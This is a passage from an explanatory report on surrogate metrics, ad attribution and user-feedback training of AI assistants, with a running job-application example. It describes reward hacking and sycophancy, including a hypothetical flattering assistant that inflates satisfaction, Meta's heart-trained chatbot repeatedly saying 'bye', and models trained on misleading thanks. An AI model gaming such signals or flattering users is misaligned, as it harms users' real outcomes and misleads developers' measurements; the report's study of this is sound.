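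When there are many small experiments, chance differences between groups can reintroduce confounding. If one group has more strong candidates by chance, its satisfaction and interview rate will both be higher, and a regression across experiments will treat this as an effect of satisfaction on interviews. Bibaut and colleagues split each group in half and combine the errors of the two halves, whose random noise is unrelated. Their basic method assumes that the hidden cause adds to the outcome separately from the early signals. An extension handles some effects that bypass the main signals, if other early measurements reveal enough about them.

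*The Proximal Surrogate Index* by Hung and Chen (2026) presents a method for cases without a library of experiments. The method needs two kinds of noisy measurement of the hidden cause. One kind must be unaffected by the treatment and the early signals, such as a test score from before a job-training programme. The other must not directly affect the late outcome, such as a survey of soft skills after the programme. (These are also called "proxy variables", but they stand in for the hidden cause instead of the late outcome.) With both, the method can separate the effect of the early signal from that of ability or motivation.

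Hung and Chen tested their method on Job Corps, an American job-training programme, and came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. For the job-application assistant, the measurements might be years of experience and the user's confidence after the conversation. But the method also assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. None of its data contain both the treatment and the late outcome, so it cannot detect a direct harm like that of the flattering model.

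### How the index has performed

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method on 1,098 test groups at Netflix. They predicted a metric's daily average over 63 days from its values in the first 14 days, and compared the conclusions with those from the full 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time on whether an effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither.

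That figure is less impressive than it sounds, since about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, and the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes the index would have launched, 79% were also significantly positive after 63 days. The index found 65% of the changes that deserved a launch, and never picked one that turned out significantly negative. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches, but shorter tests could free up far more capacity than that.

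The task in the *Boston Globe* study was harder because the researchers had to choose who should get the discount. In the first experiment, the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers for eight weeks. The index used six months of revenue and reading habits. After 18 months, the researchers compared a targeting rule based on the index with one based on actual 18-month revenue. The index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, and the two rules gave the same result for 72% of subscribers.

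The researchers correctly call the rules statistically indistinguishable, but a loss of $24 would be large relative to the $40 per subscriber they had projected gaining over three years from targeting with the index. The comparison with simpler proxies is more informative. Rules that maximized revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discount. An index based on the first month also failed, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and subscribers had not yet seen the price go back up. An assistant's developer could make the same mistake by measuring the signals while users are still enjoying its praise.

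*Evaluating for the Long Term* by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathers the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought it rare for an effect to change sign between the short and the long run, and thought the published literature overstates the danger because reversals make better stories. The exceptions cluster in changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive ways of making money from games:

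| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality rules from its ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

Flattery seems closer to these cases than to a typical app design change, because it also pleases people at the moment of use. The general rule that signs rarely reverse is therefore little reassurance here.

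The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, the early value of the long-run metric itself. For the job-application assistant, that would be the number of interviews the user gets in the first week. This is a safer signal than satisfaction because the assistant can't raise it by praising the user, although it favours advice that works quickly, as earlier sections showed.

A permanent change raises a further difficulty because it keeps affecting users after the early signals have been recorded. If someone uses a flattering assistant for a year, the first week's signals can't reflect the full effect of the flattery. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) deals with this by using one model to predict later outcomes from the current signals and the continuing treatment, and another to predict the later signals.

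*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found signs in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash that both surrogacy and comparability fail. Its method predicts a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days, using past experiments with similar early effects rather than predictions for individual users. This allows for effects that bypass the individual signals, but each long experiment counts as only one data point. Sigerson and colleagues say many organizations have too few long experiments to learn this way.

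### Errors that are hard to detect

How wrong can the index be before anyone notices? Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, simulated experiments in which part of the treatment's effect bypasses the early signal. If the treatment moves the signal by g, each unit of the signal moves the outcome by b, and the direct effect is d, then:

true effect = b × g + d

The index recovers b × g and misses nearly all of d. Chen compares it with PPI++ (from *prediction-powered inference*), a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It corrects the index with the late outcomes that have already arrived:

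estimate = late effect among followed users + λ × (index effect among all users − index effect among followed users)

The factor λ depends on how well the index predicts the outcome. Suppose the developer of the flattering assistant follows a random fifth of users in each group. Among them, the interview rate is 2.3 points lower with the new model. The index predicts a rise of 5.6 points for these users and 6 points across all users. With λ = 1, the estimate is −2.3 + (6 − 5.6), or −1.9 points. The index's error cancels out, so the index only reduces sampling noise.

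The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect, in simulations with 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 had a known late outcome. The last column shows how often a statistical test flagged the disagreement between the two estimates:

| Share of the effect that bypasses the signal | Surrogate index | PPI++ | Test raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 95.2% | 5.6% |
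| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% | 13% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% | 63% |

When a fifth of the effect bypasses the signal, the index is already unreliable, and the test misses the problem about seven times out of eight. A larger experiment makes the test more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's confidence interval, so smaller errors are enough to put the true value outside it.

Chen found the same pattern in real data. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the early signal was a visit to the shop's website and the outcome was a purchase. The emails brought more visitors, and those visitors were also more likely to buy (6.4% against 5.4%). The index did not account for the second effect, so it missed a quarter of the gain. Its confidence interval contained the full-data result in only 7% of trials, and the test detected a problem in 11%. In an advertising experiment by Criteo with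 14 million users, the index missed nearly half of the effect. The test detected this in every trial, but usually failed to do so with random subsets of up to 300,000 of those users.

The index performed similarly badly when the comparability assumption failed. When the link between signal and outcome grew from 0.5 in the past data to 0.7 in the new data, the index's intervals contained the true value only 31% of the time.

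PPI++ is safer than the index but saves less time. In a simulated six-week experiment where surrogacy held, the index was as precise after two and a half weeks as the actual outcomes were after six, while PPI++ saved only about half a week. PPI++ also needs the followed users to be a random sample. When they were the earliest users and the treatment's effect grew over time, its intervals contained the true value 57% of the time. The intervals are also less reliable when outcomes are rare. With 30,000 of the Criteo users, of whom only about 0.3% bought anything, they contained the true value 85% of the time.

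Chen still recommends PPI++ as the main analysis and the index as a secondary check. Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that chooses among several index-based estimates by their estimated error, using an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy as the benchmark.

### Judging a model and training one

All of this evidence comes from using a proxy to judge a finished product. The designers built something they thought would be an improvement, then looked at the proxy. A developer can also use the proxy as a training target, by rewarding the model for every response that raises it. A proxy's success in judging products doesn't justify training on it. (A later section covers Meta's use of "love" reactions as a proxy for retention.)

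Suppose instead that the developer's past experiments all tested clearer explanations, and that each raised satisfaction by 5 points and interviews by 1 point, exactly as the index predicted. Satisfaction would look like an excellent proxy. But if the developer then trains a model to maximize satisfaction, training will favour flattery, because flattery can add 30 points and clearer explanations only 5. The validation was correct, but it covered only changes that people made to help users. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that nobody would have thought to test.

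The instrumental-variable method doesn't prevent this. From the experiments on clearer explanations, it would correctly estimate that a 5-point gain in satisfaction comes with a 1-point gain in interviews, and it would then forecast a 6-point gain in interviews from flattery. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar worry from one of their experts, who called it metric gaming. A platform may find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then start sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

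The two uses differ partly in how strongly they select for a high score on the proxy. Comparing two finished models by satisfaction selects only weakly. Picking the best of a thousand versions selects much more strongly, so the winner's satisfaction score is likely to overstate its value. Training selects more strongly still, because every update moves the model towards a higher score. A developer can keep some signals out of training and use them only for evaluation, but flattery may well raise those too.

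### Checking the proxy against mature outcomes

A proxy that passed one check can fail after the next round of training, so a developer would have to check it against final outcomes again. This requires randomly assigning users to the old or new model and running both until the outcomes are known. With the exponential delays assumed earlier, 94% of interviews arrive within four weeks, but a change of career or diet would take much longer.

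The number of users needed depends on the question. By a standard power calculation, about 400 users per group give an 80% chance of detecting that the flattering model falls eight percentage points short of its forecast. Detecting that it is worse than the old model, at 18% against 20%, takes about 6,000 per group. As the outcomes come in, they should gradually replace the proxy in decisions. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how to weight the two. The outcome gets more weight as the experiment grows, and the proxy gets more weight the better it has tracked the outcome in past experiments.

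Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms usually stop bad changes early, so long experiments mostly test a proxy on good ones. To test it on bad changes too, the developer would need to follow some users of rejected versions, as long as those versions do no serious harm. Each test would also have to include the kind of change that training has just produced, because a proxy that works for clearer explanations may fail for warmer ones.

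Finally, both groups would have to report their outcomes equally often. Satisfied users are probably more willing to answer a follow-up survey, so the check could favour the flattering model, just as unequal reporting favoured the worse style of advice in the earlier example.

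## Did the ad or the advice cause the outcome?

Suppose every window has closed and every user has reported back, so the developer knows that 200 of the 1,000 job applicants got an interview. Some of those 200 would have got one without the assistant. The *incremental effect* of an ad or a piece of advice is the difference between the outcome with it and what the outcome would have been without it. Correcting for delay can recover the total of 200 interviews, but it can't show how many of them the assistant caused.

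### How platforms assign credit

People often click on several ads before they buy, so platforms need a rule for crediting the sale. Google's *About attribution models* gives the example of a customer who books a table in Florence after four searches, clicking on the same restaurant's ad each time. The first search is for restaurants in Tuscany, and the last includes the restaurant's name. *Last-click attribution* gives all the credit to the last ad, while *multi-touch attribution* divides it among several. Google used to offer fixed formulas for dividing the credit, but has replaced them with a "data-driven" model that estimates each ad's contribution from the advertiser's past data. Like the length of the attribution window, the choice of rule affects Google's automated bidding.

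A customer who searches for a restaurant by name has probably already decided to go there, and might have clicked the ordinary search result if there had been no ad. Splitting the credit among four ads instead of giving it all to one doesn't help if the customer would have come without any of them.

At TikTok, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, measured how large this error can be. They compared the number of new users that attribution credited to paid ads with the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in, and defined:

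cannibalization rate = 1 − incremental conversions / credited conversions

In the eight comparisons reported in detail, attribution overstated the effect of the ads by 179% to 334%, so roughly 64% to 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway. This kind of attribution favours channels that reach people who are already likely to join.

### Accurate predictions that favour the wrong ad

A perfect delay model doesn't remove this error. Suppose a shop earns $40 per sale and can show one of two ads. Ad A goes to people who left shoes in their online basket, and ad B goes to people who have never visited the shop. The model predicts both final conversion rates exactly:

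| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| People who buy after seeing the ad | 10% | 3% |
| People who would have bought without it | 9.5% | 1% |
| Value per person, by conversion rate | $4.00 | $1.20 |
| Value per person, by incremental effect | $0.20 | $0.80 |

A bidder that relies on the conversion rate will pay over three times as much to show ad A as ad B, although ad B brings in four times as many extra sales. Better labels would make the bidder's conversion estimates more certain, but they would not correct this mistake.

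### Holding ads back at random

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without an ad. A *holdout experiment* gets around this by withholding the ad from a random group and comparing averages. Google's *About Conversion Lift* describes a test of this kind, and Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, explain how Facebook's version works:

1. The platform randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Typically about 90% of users go into the test group.
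2. Ads compete for each space in an auction as usual. If the advertiser's ad wins a space on a control user's page, the platform shows the runner-up instead. Control users therefore see what they would have seen if the campaign had never existed.
3. The platform compares the conversion rates of the two whole groups, including test users who never saw the ad.
4. To estimate the effect on people who did see it, the platform divides the difference by the share of the test group that saw it, typically 77%.

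Step 3 includes everyone because the people who see an ad aren't a random sample. They visit Facebook more often, they tend to be more active online, and the platform has picked them as likely buyers. Comparing them with people who missed the ad would mix up these differences with the ad's effect.

Delay still matters in a holdout experiment, because an ad can bring forward a purchase that would have happened later. Li and colleagues adjust their experiments for this. An AI assistant that helps with job applications could similarly bring interviews forward. Suppose 20% of assisted applicants and 18% of unassisted ones eventually get an interview, but the assisted ones apply sooner, so 60% of their interviews arrive in the first week, compared with half for the unassisted group. On day seven the rates are 12% and 9%, a gap of three points that will shrink to two. A developer who fits one delay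 curve to both groups will overestimate the assistant's effect on the eventual interview rate.

### Can better data replace the experiment?

Holdouts take money and effort, so advertisers would like to estimate an ad's effect from ordinary logs. Gordon and colleagues tested this on 663 Facebook experiments with a median size of over 7 million users. They ignored the control groups and tried to recover the experimental results by comparing test users who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, using more than 5,000 facts about each user.

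One method, matching, estimates how likely each user was to see the ad and compares users with similar chances. The other, double machine learning, also predicts how likely each user was to convert, and uses both predictions to adjust the comparison. The table gives the median *lift*, which is the number of extra conversions as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
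|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the median lift for final steps almost fivefold. The researchers think the problem is the data rather than the models, because platforms usually don't store the details of the moment that each auction depends on, such as the competing bids and the platform's latest predictions about the user.

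Logs are more useful when combined with experiments. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) treats each of 2,226 Meta ad experiments as one training example for a model that predicts a campaign's extra conversions per dollar from features such as its budget, click rate and last-click conversions. On campaigns left out of training, the model's predictions explained 88% of the variation in the experimental results, compared with 19% for last-click counts alone. When the model was trained on only 50 experiments, the figure was 37%. Accuracy also fell when the training and test campaigns came from different years.

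Li and colleagues similarly use experiments to correct TikTok's daily counts. The correction reduced the error by 91% compared with uncorrected attribution. After TikTok used the corrected counts to shift its budget, the cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

The platforms now sell versions of this idea. Google calibrates its data-driven attribution with evidence about incremental effects, according to its *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports that Meta's Incremental Attribution tool learned from thousands of past campaigns, so advertisers can use it without withholding ads from anyone. No assistant developer is known to have a comparable library of experiments with late outcomes.

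### Two points or five?

Suppose the developer randomly offers the job-application assistant to half of a large group of applicants, and 20% of those offered it get an interview, compared with 18% of the rest. The incremental effect is two percentage points, so nine in ten of the interviews that followed the assistant's advice would have happened anyway. With only 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points either way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the assistant helped.

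Not everyone acts on advice. Suppose the assistant advises people to write a separate cover letter for each job. In the group with the assistant, 70% do so, compared with 30% in the other group, so the advice leads 40% of users to act differently. If it works only by changing what these people do, the whole two-point gain belongs to them:

effect among people who acted differently = (20% − 18%) / (70% − 30%) = 5 points

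These numbers could come from three kinds of applicant:

| Type of applicant | Share | Interview rate without the assistant | Interview rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes separate letters anyway | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Writes them only because of the advice | 40% | 18% | 23% |
| Never writes them | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Everyone | 100% | 18% | 20% |

A developer without a control group might overestimate the effect of writing separate letters by comparing assisted users who wrote them with those who didn't. Their interview rates are 23.4% and 12%, but most of that gap exists because stronger applicants were more likely to write separate letters.

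The division is valid only under certain assumptions. In the ad experiments, Gordon and colleagues rely on random assignment, on the assignment affecting purchases only through seeing the ad, and on one user's assignment not affecting another user's purchases. For the assistant, we also have to assume that the advice doesn't put anyone off writing separate letters. (An ad experiment avoids this last problem because control users can't see the ad at all.)

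Assistants are likely to violate the second assumption because a single conversation can affect the outcome in several ways. If the assistant also corrects spelling, and this accounts for half a point of the gain, the effect of separate letters is 1.5/0.4, or 3.75 points. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any error in the gain credited to separate letters by 2.5.

Interference between users is also a bigger concern than in advertising, since applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose employers would have interviewed 19% of each group without the assistant. If the assistant shifts one percentage point of interviews from the control group to the assisted group, the experiment will show rates of 18% for the control group and 20% for the assisted group, although the total number of interviews hasn't changed. Each user still has a reason to want the assistant, but the two-point difference doesn't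 measure what would happen if everyone had it.

Experiments on help with job applications have had mixed results. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports on nearly half a million people in an online labour market, some of whom were randomly offered software that corrects writing errors. The offer increased hiring. The experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved applicants' cover letters but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. A developer who used letter quality as a proxy would have counted the help as a success.

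### A trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomized trial that followed users after they received advice from an AI. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people who were broadly representative of the UK population (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Each participant talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, for 20 minutes.

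The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific advice that people could act on, and whether the model had personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest.

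Participants completed questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life before the conversation, right after it, and again two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, and there was no sign that dropout differed between conditions. Most developers could expect a much lower response rate from ordinary users.

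At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The results for well-being were less encouraging:

| Outcome | Personal advice compared with hobby conversation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | 16 points higher | 10 to 22 points higher |
| Well-being straight after the conversation | 0.09 lower | 0.15 to 0.03 lower |
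| Well-being two to three weeks later | 0.02 lower | 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher |

The immediate difference may be due more to the topic than to the advice, since talking about a hobby is usually more pleasant than talking about a problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level. People in the two groups were also about equally likely to say that the advice they followed had made them feel better.

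In every condition, including the control group, around 6–8% of participants had meaningfully worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. Without the control group, a developer might have made the opposite mistake and blamed the advice for this.

### What "advice followed" would have taught

If a developer had trained an assistant on these conversations, with a reward of 1 whenever someone reported following the advice, the training would have favoured personal problems over hobbies as a topic. People followed advice about personal problems more often, but it did no more for their well-being than advice about hobbies, and they felt slightly worse straight after the conversation.

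Training would also have favoured using personal information, which raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In this case that would have been reasonable, since people who got personalized advice scored 0.05 higher on well-being at the follow-up than those who got general advice, though no higher than the control group.

In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the model flattered them more. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause, but a reward model would still learn the correlation and could reward flattery too.

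Comparing people who followed the advice with those who didn't would have made the assistant look useful. In the personal-advice conditions, the well-being of those who followed it had improved by 0.11 more than that of those who didn't by the follow-up. But the gap in the control group was larger, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Comparing applicants who wrote separate letters with those who didn't has the same problem.

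Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The model also made suggestions about hobbies, so the two groups received different advice. The 16-point gap therefore does not measure the share of people who acted differently because of the personal advice, and dividing a change in well-being by it would be meaningless. Self-reports could distort the job-application example too. If 40% of users say they acted differently because of the advice but only 25% did, the effect among those who did is eight points, not five.

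A single 20-minute session with one older model can't show what months of regular use would do. Most of the problems were fairly minor, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, which ordinary products may not do. Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether talking to the model was better than not talking to it. General well-being is also a crude measure of whether career or medical advice helped, because someone could get an interview, or a referral to the right doctor, without scoring higher three weeks later. The trial is good evidence that following advice is a poor measure of benefiting from it, but weaker evidence that the advice was useless.

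### Which comparisons a developer can run

Refusing to help a random group of existing users would be hard to justify, especially when they ask about their health. It might also fail as an experiment, because many of them would turn to another assistant, and the experiment would then compare two products. A developer can more easily offer a random group something extra, as in the résumé experiment. Nobody loses help they already had, and the adherence calculation accounts for people who ignore the offer.

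Comparing two versions of an assistant is also reasonable when the developer has no good reason to think either is worse. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. One version had no personal information, another used summaries of earlier conversations, and a third used a survey that participants had filled in.

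An internal ethics board approved the study. In a pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotions in a conversation, and they changed its instructions in every version before the main trial. Afterwards, they told participants which version they had used and offered to delete their data.

People's sense of closeness to the assistant, and their view of its competence and usefulness, changed mostly because they kept using it, whether they had the version with memory or the one without personal information. The version without personal information was essential because a developer who gave everyone the version with memory would probably have credited the memory for these changes.

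The harder cases are versions the developer suspects are harmful, such as the flattering model. Knowing how much harm flattery does would be valuable, but that hardly justifies giving the model to people making decisions about their marriage or medication. The developer could test it on low-stakes tasks with volunteers who know that some versions may give worse advice, and stop early if the results are bad. But volunteers may be warier than ordinary users, so the test could underestimate the harm.

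### Crediting a single response

All these experiments measure average effects. If someone gets an interview after using the assistant, no experiment can show whether that person would have got it anyway, let alone which of ten replies made the difference. Advertisers have the same difficulty with individual ads. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes randomized experiments as too noisy and too coarse to assign credit to individual ads on their own, so Amazon combines them with machine-learning models that divide the credit.

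A developer training an assistant doesn't always need to know what would have happened without help. If one response to a request leads to interviews for 20% of users and another leads to interviews for 19%, the first is better by one percentage point, whether 18% or 5% would have gotten interviews without help. An ad platform needs that baseline to decide whom to spend money on, but an assistant has to answer whoever asks, so its training depends on the difference between the responses it could give.

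An assistant's developer is also better placed than Facebook to measure that difference. A response depends only on the text the model has read and on chance, because models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. A developer who stores all of that text, with the users' permission, therefore has a record of everything except chance that influenced the response. When two users present the same text, any difference between the responses they get is due to chance.

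No two users submit exactly the same text, so a reward model has to generalize from similar cases, and it can overlook differences that affect the outcome. Suppose the assistant makes light edits to strong drafts and rewrites weak ones. Users who get light edits will then get more interviews, and a reward model that measures draft quality poorly may learn to score light edits higher for all drafts. To prevent this, the developer could choose at random between a light edit and a rewrite when either is acceptable.

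The experiment would then measure the average effect of an editing style, which is easier to estimate than the effect of one reply. Detecting a difference between 18% and 20% takes about 6,000 users per group, as calculated earlier. If changing one reply out of ten makes a tenth as much difference, the developer would need about a hundred times as many users, or 600,000 per group, and would have to learn the outcome for each one.

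## Learning from what assistant users do next

Developers who have described training on real use rely on behaviour their products already record, such as a heart on a message, a complaint in the next message, or an edit that stays in the code. They do not track late outcomes for hundreds of thousands of users. The recorded signals all arrive before the outcome the user wanted, and very few users give explicit signals.

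### Meta's training on "love" reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more hearts. To choose a signal, they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

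This link is a weak basis for training. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, and the training eventually raised that by 28%, to 0.128%. If the regression counted hearts per message, that increase would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of staying. Even that gain assumes that giving hearts causes people to stay, but people who like chatbots may do both. Retention also doesn't measure whether people get good advice from the chatbot.

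The researchers then trained a reward model on a million conversations, labeling each reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. A label of 0 is correct for predicting hearts when a reply got none, but it is nearly meaningless as a label for quality, because 999 replies in 1,000 get no heart, including most of the good ones. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

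In the final training, hearts were one of three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on the judgements of expert annotators. The researchers trained three versions with different weights on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (higher is better) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
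| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in a way the developer didn't intend. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so an assistant like that might write a warm cover letter without asking which job it was for.

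Han and colleagues limited the damage by choosing a lower weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but haven't tested this.

### The signals Meta kept

A different team at Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and came to trust user signals less. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tried five signals: whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, and written feedback. They kept only the next-message signal and the thumbs-up, and gave both a minor role. The model wrote several responses to a prompt, and predictions of the two signals helped to choose which one to use as a training example. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of responses.

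The team considered the signals too easy to exploit to be used as direct rewards. Users usually saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and rarely gave one to a clarifying question, so training on thumbs would favour long answers over questions. This resembles last-click attribution. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, when users were saying thanks or goodnight. Some topics drew a much higher share of positive reactions than others, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the topic and ignoring the quality of the response. The reward model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded before the response.

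Annotators' preferences did not fully prevent over-optimization. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 of the chat model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% in activity per active user. Engagement is close to the purpose of characters that people talk to for fun. But people may keep returning to a job-application assistant because employers keep rejecting them, so their engagement may not mean the assistant is helping.

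### Complaints in the next message

Users of work assistants rarely give explicit ratings either. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated about 0.6% of its responses, and only 2% of conversations included a rating. The researchers covered far more responses by measuring the sentiment of the programmer's next message, which is available whenever the conversation continues.

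The next message can also show which part of a response was wrong. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that gives the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in its original response:

signal for a word = log P(word, given the request and the complaint) − log P(word, given the request alone)

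The model computes the probability of each word in its response given the words before it, once with the user's complaint and once without. If the complaint makes a word less likely, that word gets a negative signal, and training makes the model less likely to use it next time.

This works for faults the user can see. An applicant can complain that a letter is too long, but not that recruiters will find it dull.

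### Edits that stay and products that sell

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and the team's software turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards.
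2. Training adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards.
3. The team runs the new version through its own tests, in case it has become worse.
4. If the results are good, users get the new version.

The team trains on real use because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In a live test of Composer 1.5 in 2026, the measure of edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error, and faster responses alone might have made users happier. (Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards, which a later section describes.)

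Feedback usually comes within an hour of an edit, which is too soon to reveal most mistakes. In the earlier example of reversible edits, an edit that survived for an hour would have a 70.1% chance of being good, up from 70%. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

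The online shop JD.com uses purchases to train its shopping assistant. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use conversations that ended in a purchase and reward the model for ranking the purchased product highly. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. A second stage of training uses customers' next messages, but leaves out cases where the customer changed the subject or gave up, because these reveal little about how to improve the recommendation. Leaving out customers who gave up seems too generous to the assistant, since someone who leaves after three bad suggestions has also judged them.

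### How far each signal is from an interview

For someone who wants help with a cover letter, the nearest equivalents of these signals would be:

| Signal | Typical wait | Equivalent for a cover letter | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Seconds | The user likes the letter | Whether the user sends it, and how employers respond |
| Another message | Up to ten minutes | The user asks for a change, or for another letter | Whether the first letter was any good, and everything after that |
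| A complaint, or none | Minutes | The user points out a wrong date | Faults the user can't see, and everything after that |
| An edit that stays | Under an hour | The user keeps the suggested paragraph | Whether the user sends the letter, and how employers respond |
| A purchase | By the end of the session | The user submits the application | How employers respond |

All five stop before an employer has read the letter. The first three also stop before the user has acted on the advice, and many users never do. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 64.8% of participants who discussed their careers later said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.0% of those who discussed their health.

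### When users give thanks for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on users' reactions every night for weeks. Each day, a small language model attempted 30 new shopping tasks for simulated customers. After each attempt, the customer reacted and a judge decided whether the attempt had succeeded. At night, the model trained on the attempts the judge had accepted.

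When the judge was given the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. With a judge that saw only the customer's request and reaction, the model did almost as well in two of five runs. In the other three, its score fell to 3 or less after the first night. Some customers had thanked the model for trying and left with nothing, and the judge had counted these cases as successes.

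A stricter judge counted only reactions that were clear verdicts, and four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But it accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge with access to the outcome. By day 60 those four runs had dropped to between 9 and 22, for reasons that are still unclear.

In a second setting, the model handled customer service for airlines and shops, and customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. The strict judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%. Bad feedback probably explains only part of this drop, because training on true outcomes also lowered the share, to 13%.

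An applicant who thanks the assistant for a cover letter is in the same position as these customers, because no employer has read the letter yet.

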